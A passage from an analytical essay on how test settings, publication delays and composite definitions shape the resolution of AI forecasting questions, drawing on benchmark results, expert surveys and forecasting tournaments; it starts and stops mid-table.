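| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 percentage points, and the gains differed widely between models. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual limits were already high. On HealthBench, though, models got more than 600 times as many tokens and hardly improved. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

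McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers to each problem and gave full credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct. A programmer can use automatic tests to give a model such feedback, but someone asking an open research question usually can't provide it.

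Specialised agent software does not always help either. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose software with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat the general-purpose software in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% with GPT-5, so neither difference was statistically significant. Companies design these agents for users who check in on the work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help even though no user was present.

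METR also raised Opus 4.5's token limit from 8 million to 32 million, and its measured time horizon barely changed. METR's ordinary limit was already more than three times AISI's, and its tasks are mostly different, so both results can be right. Forecasters therefore can't add the same amount to every score to account for better testing.

### One model with two answers

A made-up example shows how the rules of a test can decide a deadline question. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and the question's threshold is 50%. In a single attempt without tools, a model always solves 20 of the problems, has a 20% chance on each of another 40, and never solves the remaining 40. With Python, its chance on the middle group rises to 40%. An attempt costs $2 without Python and $4 with it. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so the expected score after *n* attempts is

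20 + 40 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*),

where *p* is the chance of solving a problem from the middle group in one attempt.

| Attempts per problem | Cost per problem | Expected score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 without Python | $2 | 28% | No |
| 1 with Python | $4 | 36% | No |
| 2 with Python | $8 | 46% | No |
| 5 without Python | $10 | 47% | No |
| 3 with Python | $12 | 51% | Yes |
| 10 without Python | $20 | 56% | Yes |

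The answer is No with a spending limit of $10 per problem and Yes with a limit of $12. If the price of running the model halved every year, the three attempts with Python would fit within the $10 limit after about three months. The answer would then change to Yes without any change to the model.

The attempts help this much only because the benchmark counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. If the tester had to submit a single answer and picked an attempt at random, the score would go back to 28% without Python and 36% with it. Choosing the most common answer would help only on problems where the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

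As with success rates, the right spending limit depends on the user. Someone worried about what a well-funded group could do with a model needs to know how the model scores with a large budget and the best tools, while a small business needs to know how it scores on a budget the business can afford.

### From training to publication

A deadline question can merge four dates: when a developer trains a model, when someone brings out its ability, when a tester measures that ability to the question's standard, and when the result becomes public. These dates can be months apart. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by October Epoch AI had found that a higher token limit raised its FrontierMath score from 25% to 29%. The higher limit became standard on 13 November because models were increasingly running out of tokens, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. GPT-5 was therefore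 able to pass a 27% threshold in August, but it could not do so under the standard settings until November.

Forecasters have to allow for each step. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that some model will have an ability by the deadline. If so, there is an 80% chance that someone will bring it out and measure it in time, and then a 75% chance that they will publish the result in time. The right answer to the deadline question is

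0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%.

A reader who took this as the chance that the ability would exist would be 28 percentage points too low.

Even published results can change quickly. Forlini reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first listed a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 87.8% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, then at 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day. On the tier's 41 private problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Someone resolving a question with an 85% threshold would have answered yes from the first version and no from either later one. OpenAI told Fortune that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the software and the run.

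Some results come from models or settings that nobody outside the company can use. The same announcement at one point raised the reported score of an older OpenAI model on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said it was considering a return to 5.5%, because the higher score required a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. The 11.5% shouldn't count toward a question about publicly available AI, though it might count toward one about "any AI".

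Outside testers often see models early but can't publish right away, so a few people can know the answer to a deadline question while everyone else is still forecasting it. METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon only after the model is public. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. The published horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes was in line with the existing trend, so there is no sign of a distorted result.

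A model can also improve without getting a new name, so someone who follows only the names of new releases can miss the improvement. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer version completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It was the first model to complete the harder attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Academic research can be further behind. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls the effect of weak elicitation on the research literature the "publication elicitation gap" and lists slow publication, limited access to models and incomplete reporting among its possible causes. A resolver who waits for a journal article may therefore settle a question with results from an old model and an undemanding test.

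### The two scores for o3

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of two testers publishing very different scores under one model name. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of just over 25% (Fortune, 2025). On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own score of about 10% for the released o3. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) took the discrepancy as a reason to look closely at companies' claims.

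Epoch AI suggested that the gap may exist because OpenAI used more powerful agent software, more computation or a different set of problems. OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 had failed all of the other 110, it would have scored about 16%. The choice of problems therefore probably can't explain the whole gap.

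The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the December version scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with much more, while the released version scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that it had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and that users would get less computation than the December tests had used. The December model had also trained on most of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which may have inflated its scores.

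So the difference between 25% and 10% is only partly an elicitation gap, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how large that part was. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns of a similar problem with comparisons between models. If two teams each test a different model with their own agent software, the difference in scores reflects the software as well as the models, and so does any forecast based on those scores.

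Some people also suspected that OpenAI had an unfair advantage, since it funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a later model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight of the 48 private problems at least once in two runs. It solved five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen and three of the 28 it had. This is some evidence against an unfair advantage, but it doesn't settle what happened with o3.

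A question about whether any AI would reach 25% by the end of 2024 could have resolved Yes on OpenAI's announcement. If the criteria had required a test by Epoch AI, it would have resolved No. GPT-5 reached 25% with Epoch AI's set-up about eight months later. The two versions would have given quite different impressions of the pace of progress, although both would have resolved correctly under their own rules.

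### A virology threshold that models had nearly reached

Forecasters can also misjudge the date because they don't know what current models can do. The clearest example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

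The participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then considered 13 scenarios in which language models had gained particular capabilities. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the experts' estimates for a similar scenario fell to 0.4%.

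The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting, such as working out why a complicated virology experiment failed. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. The survey's threshold was higher, because a model had to match the best of five teams of virologists. The participants' median estimate for when this would happen was after 2030.

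After seeing how important the experts considered this threshold, the institute worked with SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test, to measure how well teams of virologists did. They found that o3 already matched the best team in April 2025. On the test as a whole, o3 scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the individual virologists on the same questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* states in its abstract that models had "already crossed this performance threshold".

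The median forecast was therefore more than five years too late, but misjudging the pace of progress probably explains little of the error. On the straight-line model, the wait is the distance to the threshold divided by the rate of progress. According to the institute, models reached the threshold within months of the survey. Even if it took six months, someone who expected it to take five years and was right about the distance must have underestimated the rate tenfold. The participants much more likely overestimated the distance.

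The experts had good reasons not to know this. No one had yet compared the models with teams of virologists, so they had to guess how well both the models and the best humans would do. Even with perfect knowledge of the models, someone who assumed that a top team would score 80% would have thought the threshold was far away. The institute describes the result as experts "underestimating current LLM capabilities".

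Some of the error may still have come from misjudging future progress. OpenAI released o3 only in April 2025, and participants who knew the scores of earlier models might not have expected such a strong successor so soon. The institute could have separated the two kinds of error by first asking participants what current models and virologists would score, then showing them the measured results and asking for the date. Participants who still answered 2030 would have been wrong about future progress rather than current abilities.

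The institute's forecasters made the opposite mistake about a trial in a real laboratory, where 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the outcome with forecasts from 77 superforecasters and experts. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with language models would complete all three main tasks, compared with 12% of the others. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

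The novices had to get useful help from the models on their own, and a skilled user might have got more. They also had to do the work by hand, and written advice may not be enough for that. The trial can't show which problem mattered more. But the 5.2% is more relevant to a forecast of what novices can do with AI than a score from professional testers, because that forecast should take into account the difficulty novices have in using the models.

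## Uneven abilities and questions with several conditions

Many deadline questions about AI require several abilities at once. A question about "general" AI may require one system to hold a convincing conversation, pass a mathematics exam and learn a video game. If the crossing dates for four such conditions are *T*₁ to *T*₄, the crossing date for the whole question is

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄),

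the latest of the four. Suppose AI systems meet three of the conditions next year and the fourth in ten years. The answer stays No for ten years, and nobody can tell from it whether AI meets three of the conditions or none.

The probability of a yes depends on how closely the conditions are linked. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of meeting each of the four by the deadline. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If AI will meet either all of them or none, the chance is 80%. If each condition depends on a normally distributed variable, and every pair of these variables has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 56%. The same models tend to improve at many things at once, so the right answer usually lies between 41% and 80%. Two forecasters who both give each condition an 80% chance can therefore differ by up to 39 percentage points on the whole question.

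Extra conditions also make the median date later. Suppose each of the four conditions has a median date of 2030, with a standard deviation of three years. If they are independent, the chance of meeting them all by 2030 is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. That chance reaches 50% when each condition has an 84% chance of being met, which happens one standard deviation after 2030. The median for the whole question is therefore 2033.

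### The "weakly general AI" question

One of the most popular questions of this kind is on Metaculus, where about 1,700 people have forecast when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI system". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the question's four conditions, all of which a typical college-educated person could supposedly meet easily. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said that AI had met three of them, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). The table lists each condition with Mollick's verdict.

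| Test | What the system has to do | First model to do it, according to Mollick |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Convince judges that it is the human, to the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | Score at least 90% | GPT-3 |
| SAT, an American college entrance exam | Reach the 75th percentile in mathematics from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
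| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Explore all 24 rooms using only the screen and the normal controls, within 100 hours of play | None |

The last column lists three different models, which is a problem because the question also requires a single system to meet every condition. According to the wording Matuschak copied into online notes, the system must not "simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems". It has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example. GPT-4.5 could probably do what GPT-3 and GPT-4 had done, but the resolver needs evidence about one system on all four tests.

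Forecasters have struggled to predict which condition AI would meet last. In May 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* called the Turing test the hardest condition because it was the only one in which people were trying to make the AI fail. Less than three years later, according to Mollick, AI had passed the Turing test but had not yet met the Atari game condition.

The *Montezuma's Revenge* condition may still be unmet partly because few people have a reason to run the test. Companies compete on mathematics, software and newer games, and a result on this game would attract few customers. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the ability may already exist, but that score relied on extra tools, which a resolver might not accept because the rule allows only the screen and the controls. Guides to a game this old are probably also in language models' training data, so it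 is unclear what would count as learning it within 100 hours.

The Metaculus median has moved later while AI has improved. The median forecast was 18 October 2025 when a trader created Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* Some Manifold traders bet on No because of the Atari game and the single-system rule. By June 2026, the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028, with half of the probability between 11 November 2026 and March 2032.

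Part of this delay is automatic, because when a date passes without the event, forecasters have to move the probability they had placed before that date to later dates. But if Mollick was right about the other three conditions, most of the remaining wait was for someone to test a suitable system on an old video game and publish the result. It would be a mistake to read the 2028 median as a forecast of when AI will become broadly capable.

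### Tests that disappear

The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest with a silver medal for the first program to pass a text-only Turing test, has caused trouble in other questions too. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) attracted only five forecasters, whose median was July 2031, and it resolved as Ambiguous. The organisers had last held the contest in 2019, so even a chatbot that could pass the test could not have won the medal, which probably explains the result.

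The weakly general AI question is safer because it requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal, whether or not anyone awards it. But the resolver must decide which tests qualify, including how long the conversations must last and how skilled the judges must be. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters and a median forecast of 60%. In December 2024, it was closed to new forecasts but unresolved.

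Companies can also remove the measure a question depends on. OpenAI rates the risks of its own models by category, and it dropped one category before a question about it could resolve. No change in the models could have settled that question, because OpenAI controlled both the scale and the published ratings.

This risk grows with the number of conditions. If every test has a 5% chance each year of ending or changing beyond recognition, a question that depends on one test has a 77% chance of lasting five years intact, while a question that depends on four has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). The question writer can name substitutes in advance, but someone then has to judge whether a substitute is equally hard.

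### Better than professionals in every occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the spring 2026 survey of its expert panel. The system must be commercially available, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

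The definition requires an AI to succeed in every occupation, though not at every task within one. An AI could fail at a tenth of a lawyer's non-physical tasks and still qualify, but it could not qualify if it fell short of good music teachers, even if it surpassed everyone else. With hundreds of occupations, the last success can come very late. If there were 300 and the AI had an independent 99% chance of succeeding in each by some date, the chance of succeeding in all of them by then would be about 5%. The chances are far from independent, since one model can learn many jobs, but requiring every occupation still makes the date depend heavily on the slowest one.

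The panel's dates are much later than those on Metaculus.

| Definition | Forecast made | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | June 2026 | June 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI (a harder set of tests) | June 2026 | February 2033 |
| Expert panel, AGI | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, same definition | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

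Different people answered these questions, so the definitions don't account for all of the 22-year gap between the first date and the experts' 2050. But "general AI" clearly covers several events with different dates. The AI Impacts surveys found an even larger gap between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor.

The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, and gave 2050 as the median date if it happens. Taken as one person's beliefs, these answers imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance reaches 50% around 2057, assuming a straight line between the experts' conditional dates for 50% and 75%.

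A composite definition can easily change when it is summarised, as the survey's wording shows. A footnote on the institute's page describes AGI as AI that beats "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That standard is higher than the 90th percentile, but it covers fewer tasks than the full definition seems to require. The event in the question differs from both definitions, because it happens when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. That could be before any system meets the definition, or years after one does.

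### Abilities in late 2026

Composite questions cause more trouble because current AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. The clearest divide is between work that a computer can check easily and work that needs judgment. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. The same agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, acting undetected and anticipating an opponent.

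METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added open-ended tasks like those in AI research. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

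One likely cause is the way developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success, works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to use when success takes months to confirm or when experts disagree about what success is. If this is the cause, the divide could last for some time. But forecasters can learn little from a result of zero useful designs about how close the models are to producing one, for the same reason that zero scores hid progress in the research on emergence.

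The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports figures OpenAI published on how often agents completed tasks from its researchers without anyone stepping in.

| Time a human would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success at least doubled in seven months, but the tasks also changed. Researchers may have learned which jobs to give the agents, so better models may explain only part of the increase. In interviews, the researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". They said that humans came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

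Other companies measure different things, which makes comparison hard. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research but has not significantly sped up the whole process. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings. A question about when AI will "do a quarter of AI research" could resolve Yes on Anthropic's measure even if none of the three companies had a system that could do research alone.

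### Naam's comparison with real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside the companies to directly attack forecasts based on benchmarks. It compares the length of tasks that AI completes in real work with the length implied by two well-known kinds of forecast. One is the AI 2027 scenario, which projects very rapid progress. The other converts Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam, a futurist and novelist, had already argued against expecting runaway self-improvement.

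At an 80% success rate, the horizons converted from ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. From ECI, Naam estimated that the best AI on 1 September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either kind of forecast predicted.

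The 12-minute figure is consistent with agents finishing almost half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October results gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The two horizons are so far apart because success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. Quoting only the 12 minutes gives as incomplete a picture as quoting only the 26.7 hours.

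Naam's addendum answers three objections, the most important of which concerns impossible tasks. Nobody could complete some real requests, because they are vague, rest on a mistake or depend on something broken, but people have shown that most of METR's tasks are possible. If many of OpenAI's tasks are impossible, even a perfect AI would have a low success rate. The table shows how the October estimates change if a given share of all the tasks is impossible. The shares are only illustrations.

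| Share of all tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest | 26.7 hours is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 13 min | 16 min | 98 |
| 15% | 3 h 31 min | 34 min | 48 |
| 30% | 5 h 39 min | 1 h 17 min | 21 |

The objection is therefore partly right, since impossible tasks could account for a large part of the gap, but even in the bottom row a factor of about 20 remains. These figures are rough because they come from extending a curve through two points to much shorter tasks.

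The gap doesn't depend on converting ECI into hours. In May, METR directly measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos preview, already about 15 times as long as the 12 minutes. ECI might not be the right measure, and converting it into hours is certainly risky at this level, where METR doubts even its own direct measurements.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data and that METR had to redact the strongest evidence from its study of the company. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That rate doesn't show how long a messy task Claude can complete, so the objection is still open.

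METR and OpenAI also measure time differently. METR mostly times real people, while OpenAI uses software to estimate how long a person would have needed and to judge whether the agent succeeded, according to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Errors in those estimates could make the ratios too high or too low.

There is also evidence that time horizons understate what AI can do on some tasks. Planned Obsolescence describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, and moved a very large game to another system. These tasks would have taken people weeks or months. The agents' work was not perfect, but it was better than their measured horizons suggested. All of the tasks had very precise specifications. Naam is probably right that a benchmark horizon should not be applied to ordinary office or research work, but because AI's abilities are uneven, the 12-minute figure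 should not be applied to writing a C compiler either.

### Precise conditions and vague ones

Because AI's abilities are uneven, it may meet a question's precise conditions without having the quality that people care about, or have that quality and fail on a detail. If the conditions are vague, people who agree about all the facts can still disagree about the answer. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, reports that the forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI in use. Sempere considers accepting vague terms and working hard to define them, and finds neither option "great".

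*None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would* gives an example of how precise conditions can go wrong. Someone could fine-tune a language model such as GPT-5 on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resulting single network could explain its answers, so it would satisfy the single-system rule on those tests, but it might be worse than the original at everything else. The four tests are a small sample of what a general system should be able to do, and they are no longer a good measure of generality once a system has been trained on them.

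Harder tests reduce this problem without removing it. Metaculus's question on general AI includes tasks such as assembling a model, but traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Only a few people traded, so the number means little, but the market's existence suggests that someone doubted the question was strict enough. The Metaculus question can also resolve without a demonstration. Under the rules reproduced on Manifold, it is enough to have either a credible statement by the developers or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts chosen by the author.

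The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 instead required "industry experts" to agree. One trader refused to bet because such experts are biased and the rule didn't define who they were. OpenAI has also settled a vague deadline question of its own. In the autumn of 2025 it set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that its measurements showed success. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the same report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. That fits OpenAI's definition, but a question about unaided work could easily have resolved No.

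Sempere prefers an approach from the think tank CSET, which asks several overlapping questions and combines them into an index. This takes more work, and forecasters may find the similar questions dull. An easier step is to publish a forecast for each condition alongside the forecast for all of them. Readers could then see that three conditions had been met and the fourth was waiting for a test. The question writer can also require only three of the four conditions. If the conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting at least three is 82%, compared with 41% for all four, and a single neglected test can no longer delay the answer.

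Relaxing the rule is a mistake, however, when every condition really is necessary. A company that wants to replace a whole job gets little from a system that does nine-tenths of it if a person still has to be present for the rest. OpenAI expects something similar in research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If AI made 80% of the work ten times as fast and the other 20% no faster, research as a whole would speed up by a factor of

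1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6.

Even if the 80% took no time, research would be only five times faster. The answer to a question about when AI will speed up research tenfold therefore depends on the slowest parts, including the judgment that METR's November tasks tried to measure.

A composite question is good if its conditions are parts of its subject, as tasks are parts of a job. Learning *Montezuma's Revenge* isn't part of what most people want from general AI. It was a proxy for the ability to learn from experience, and if a proxy is the last condition to be met, it can delay the answer for years without affecting what the AI is useful for. The panel's definition is much better in this respect, because people need someone to perform the occupations it covers. Its weakness is the word "every", since for most purposes it matters a great deal which occupations AI still can't perform.

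## What past forecasts show, and why their record is biased

Several of the largest known misses in past forecasts of AI were forecasts of numbers or dates, which suggests that the yes-or-no form didn't cause most of the errors. The published record is also a biased sample of forecasts, partly because a deadline question can resolve Yes early but usually can't resolve No until its deadline.

### The 2022 tournament

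The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular threats to humanity, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

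The table shows the probabilities that each group assigned to the AI results that later occurred. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. MATH is a set of competition math problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
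| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups predicted scores on the three benchmarks and the year in which an AI would win gold at the Olympiad, rather than answering yes or no about a deadline. They still underestimated AI, so the yes-or-no form can't have caused their errors.

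How bad the forecasts were depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they were linked as tightly as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. Progress in the same language models drove all four, so the misses are closer to one mistake about the pace of AI than to four separate ones.

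The participants overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the median expert forecast was $3.50 per kilogram and the median superforecaster forecast was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The participants also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

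Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual participants failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat that rule either. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a simple rule does well on both.

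An earlier set of numerical forecasts had a similar problem. Bounded Regret's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* describes forecasts commissioned by the blog's author for the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, each June from 2022 to 2025. The first MMLU result, 67.5%, was well outside the forecasters' intervals, according to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. The numerical format did not prevent this error, but it showed that the forecasters were too confident as well as too low, which a single yes-or-no answer could not have revealed.

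### The survey on 2025

Forecasters did better in the AI Digest survey, which asked 421 people about AI progress in 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter. Most had some experience working on or studying AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they expected faster AI progress than most people do. The table gives the numerical questions, with figures from Epoch AI. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 where it had set a record.

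| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
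| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-Bench Verified was 7 points too high. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but a later correction doubled the miss to almost 13 points. The Cybench forecast was the worst of the benchmark forecasts, at 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

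Some of the accuracy was luck. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested newer models that might have scored higher. The FrontierMath result depended on a version of the test with many faulty problems. Asking for a number also did not by itself make people accurate. The fifteen Metaculus forecasters who answered almost the same numerical question early in 2025 had a median of 65.7%. A few respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum.

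The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. One cause was that the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. It included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. Respondents also underestimated growth. They typically expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

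The survey also had four yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risks.

| Risk | Rise in question | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

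The median forecasts on the three resolved questions have an average Brier score of

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Most of the error came from the question on weapons. Many respondents doubted that models could give real help to people without expertise, much as the experts in the biorisk study had underestimated what models could already do.

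The subject of the questions explains these results better than whether they were numerical or yes-or-no. The accurate numerical forecasts were all of benchmark scores, for which respondents had past results to extend, while the risk ratings depended on decisions inside one company. Numerical forecasts of revenue and public opinion were off by factors of about two and three.

### A forecast that lasted a month

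Ajeya Cotra, a good forecaster who came third in the AI Digest survey, also had to revise a forecast made in a good format. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend because progress might have sped up. In February, after METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that this forecast seemed much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

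The February guess of 100 hours was more than two doublings above the January median, and a bell curve fitted to the January percentiles gives it a probability of about 1%. Part of the problem was that the January distribution was too narrow, because it left little room for a lasting change in the rate of progress.

Cotra also made a yes-or-no forecast, giving a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had suggested that this was a bit high, but after Opus 4.6, Cotra again thought 10% was about right. The two forecasts are consistent, because full automation also requires research judgment and creativity, which time horizons on software tasks don't measure well. But someone who followed only the yes-or-no forecast would have seen 10% both times and missed a fourfold increase in the expected time horizon.

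It may never be possible to score the January forecast properly, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used. The forecast shows a forecaster changing their mind, which is only indirect evidence of an error.

### Why a Brier score and a CRPS are hard to compare

A review by Metaculus staff seems to offer more direct evidence that people forecast better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no ones. Metaculus scored forecasts on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 resolved numerical ones, including questions about dates.

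| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numerical questions |
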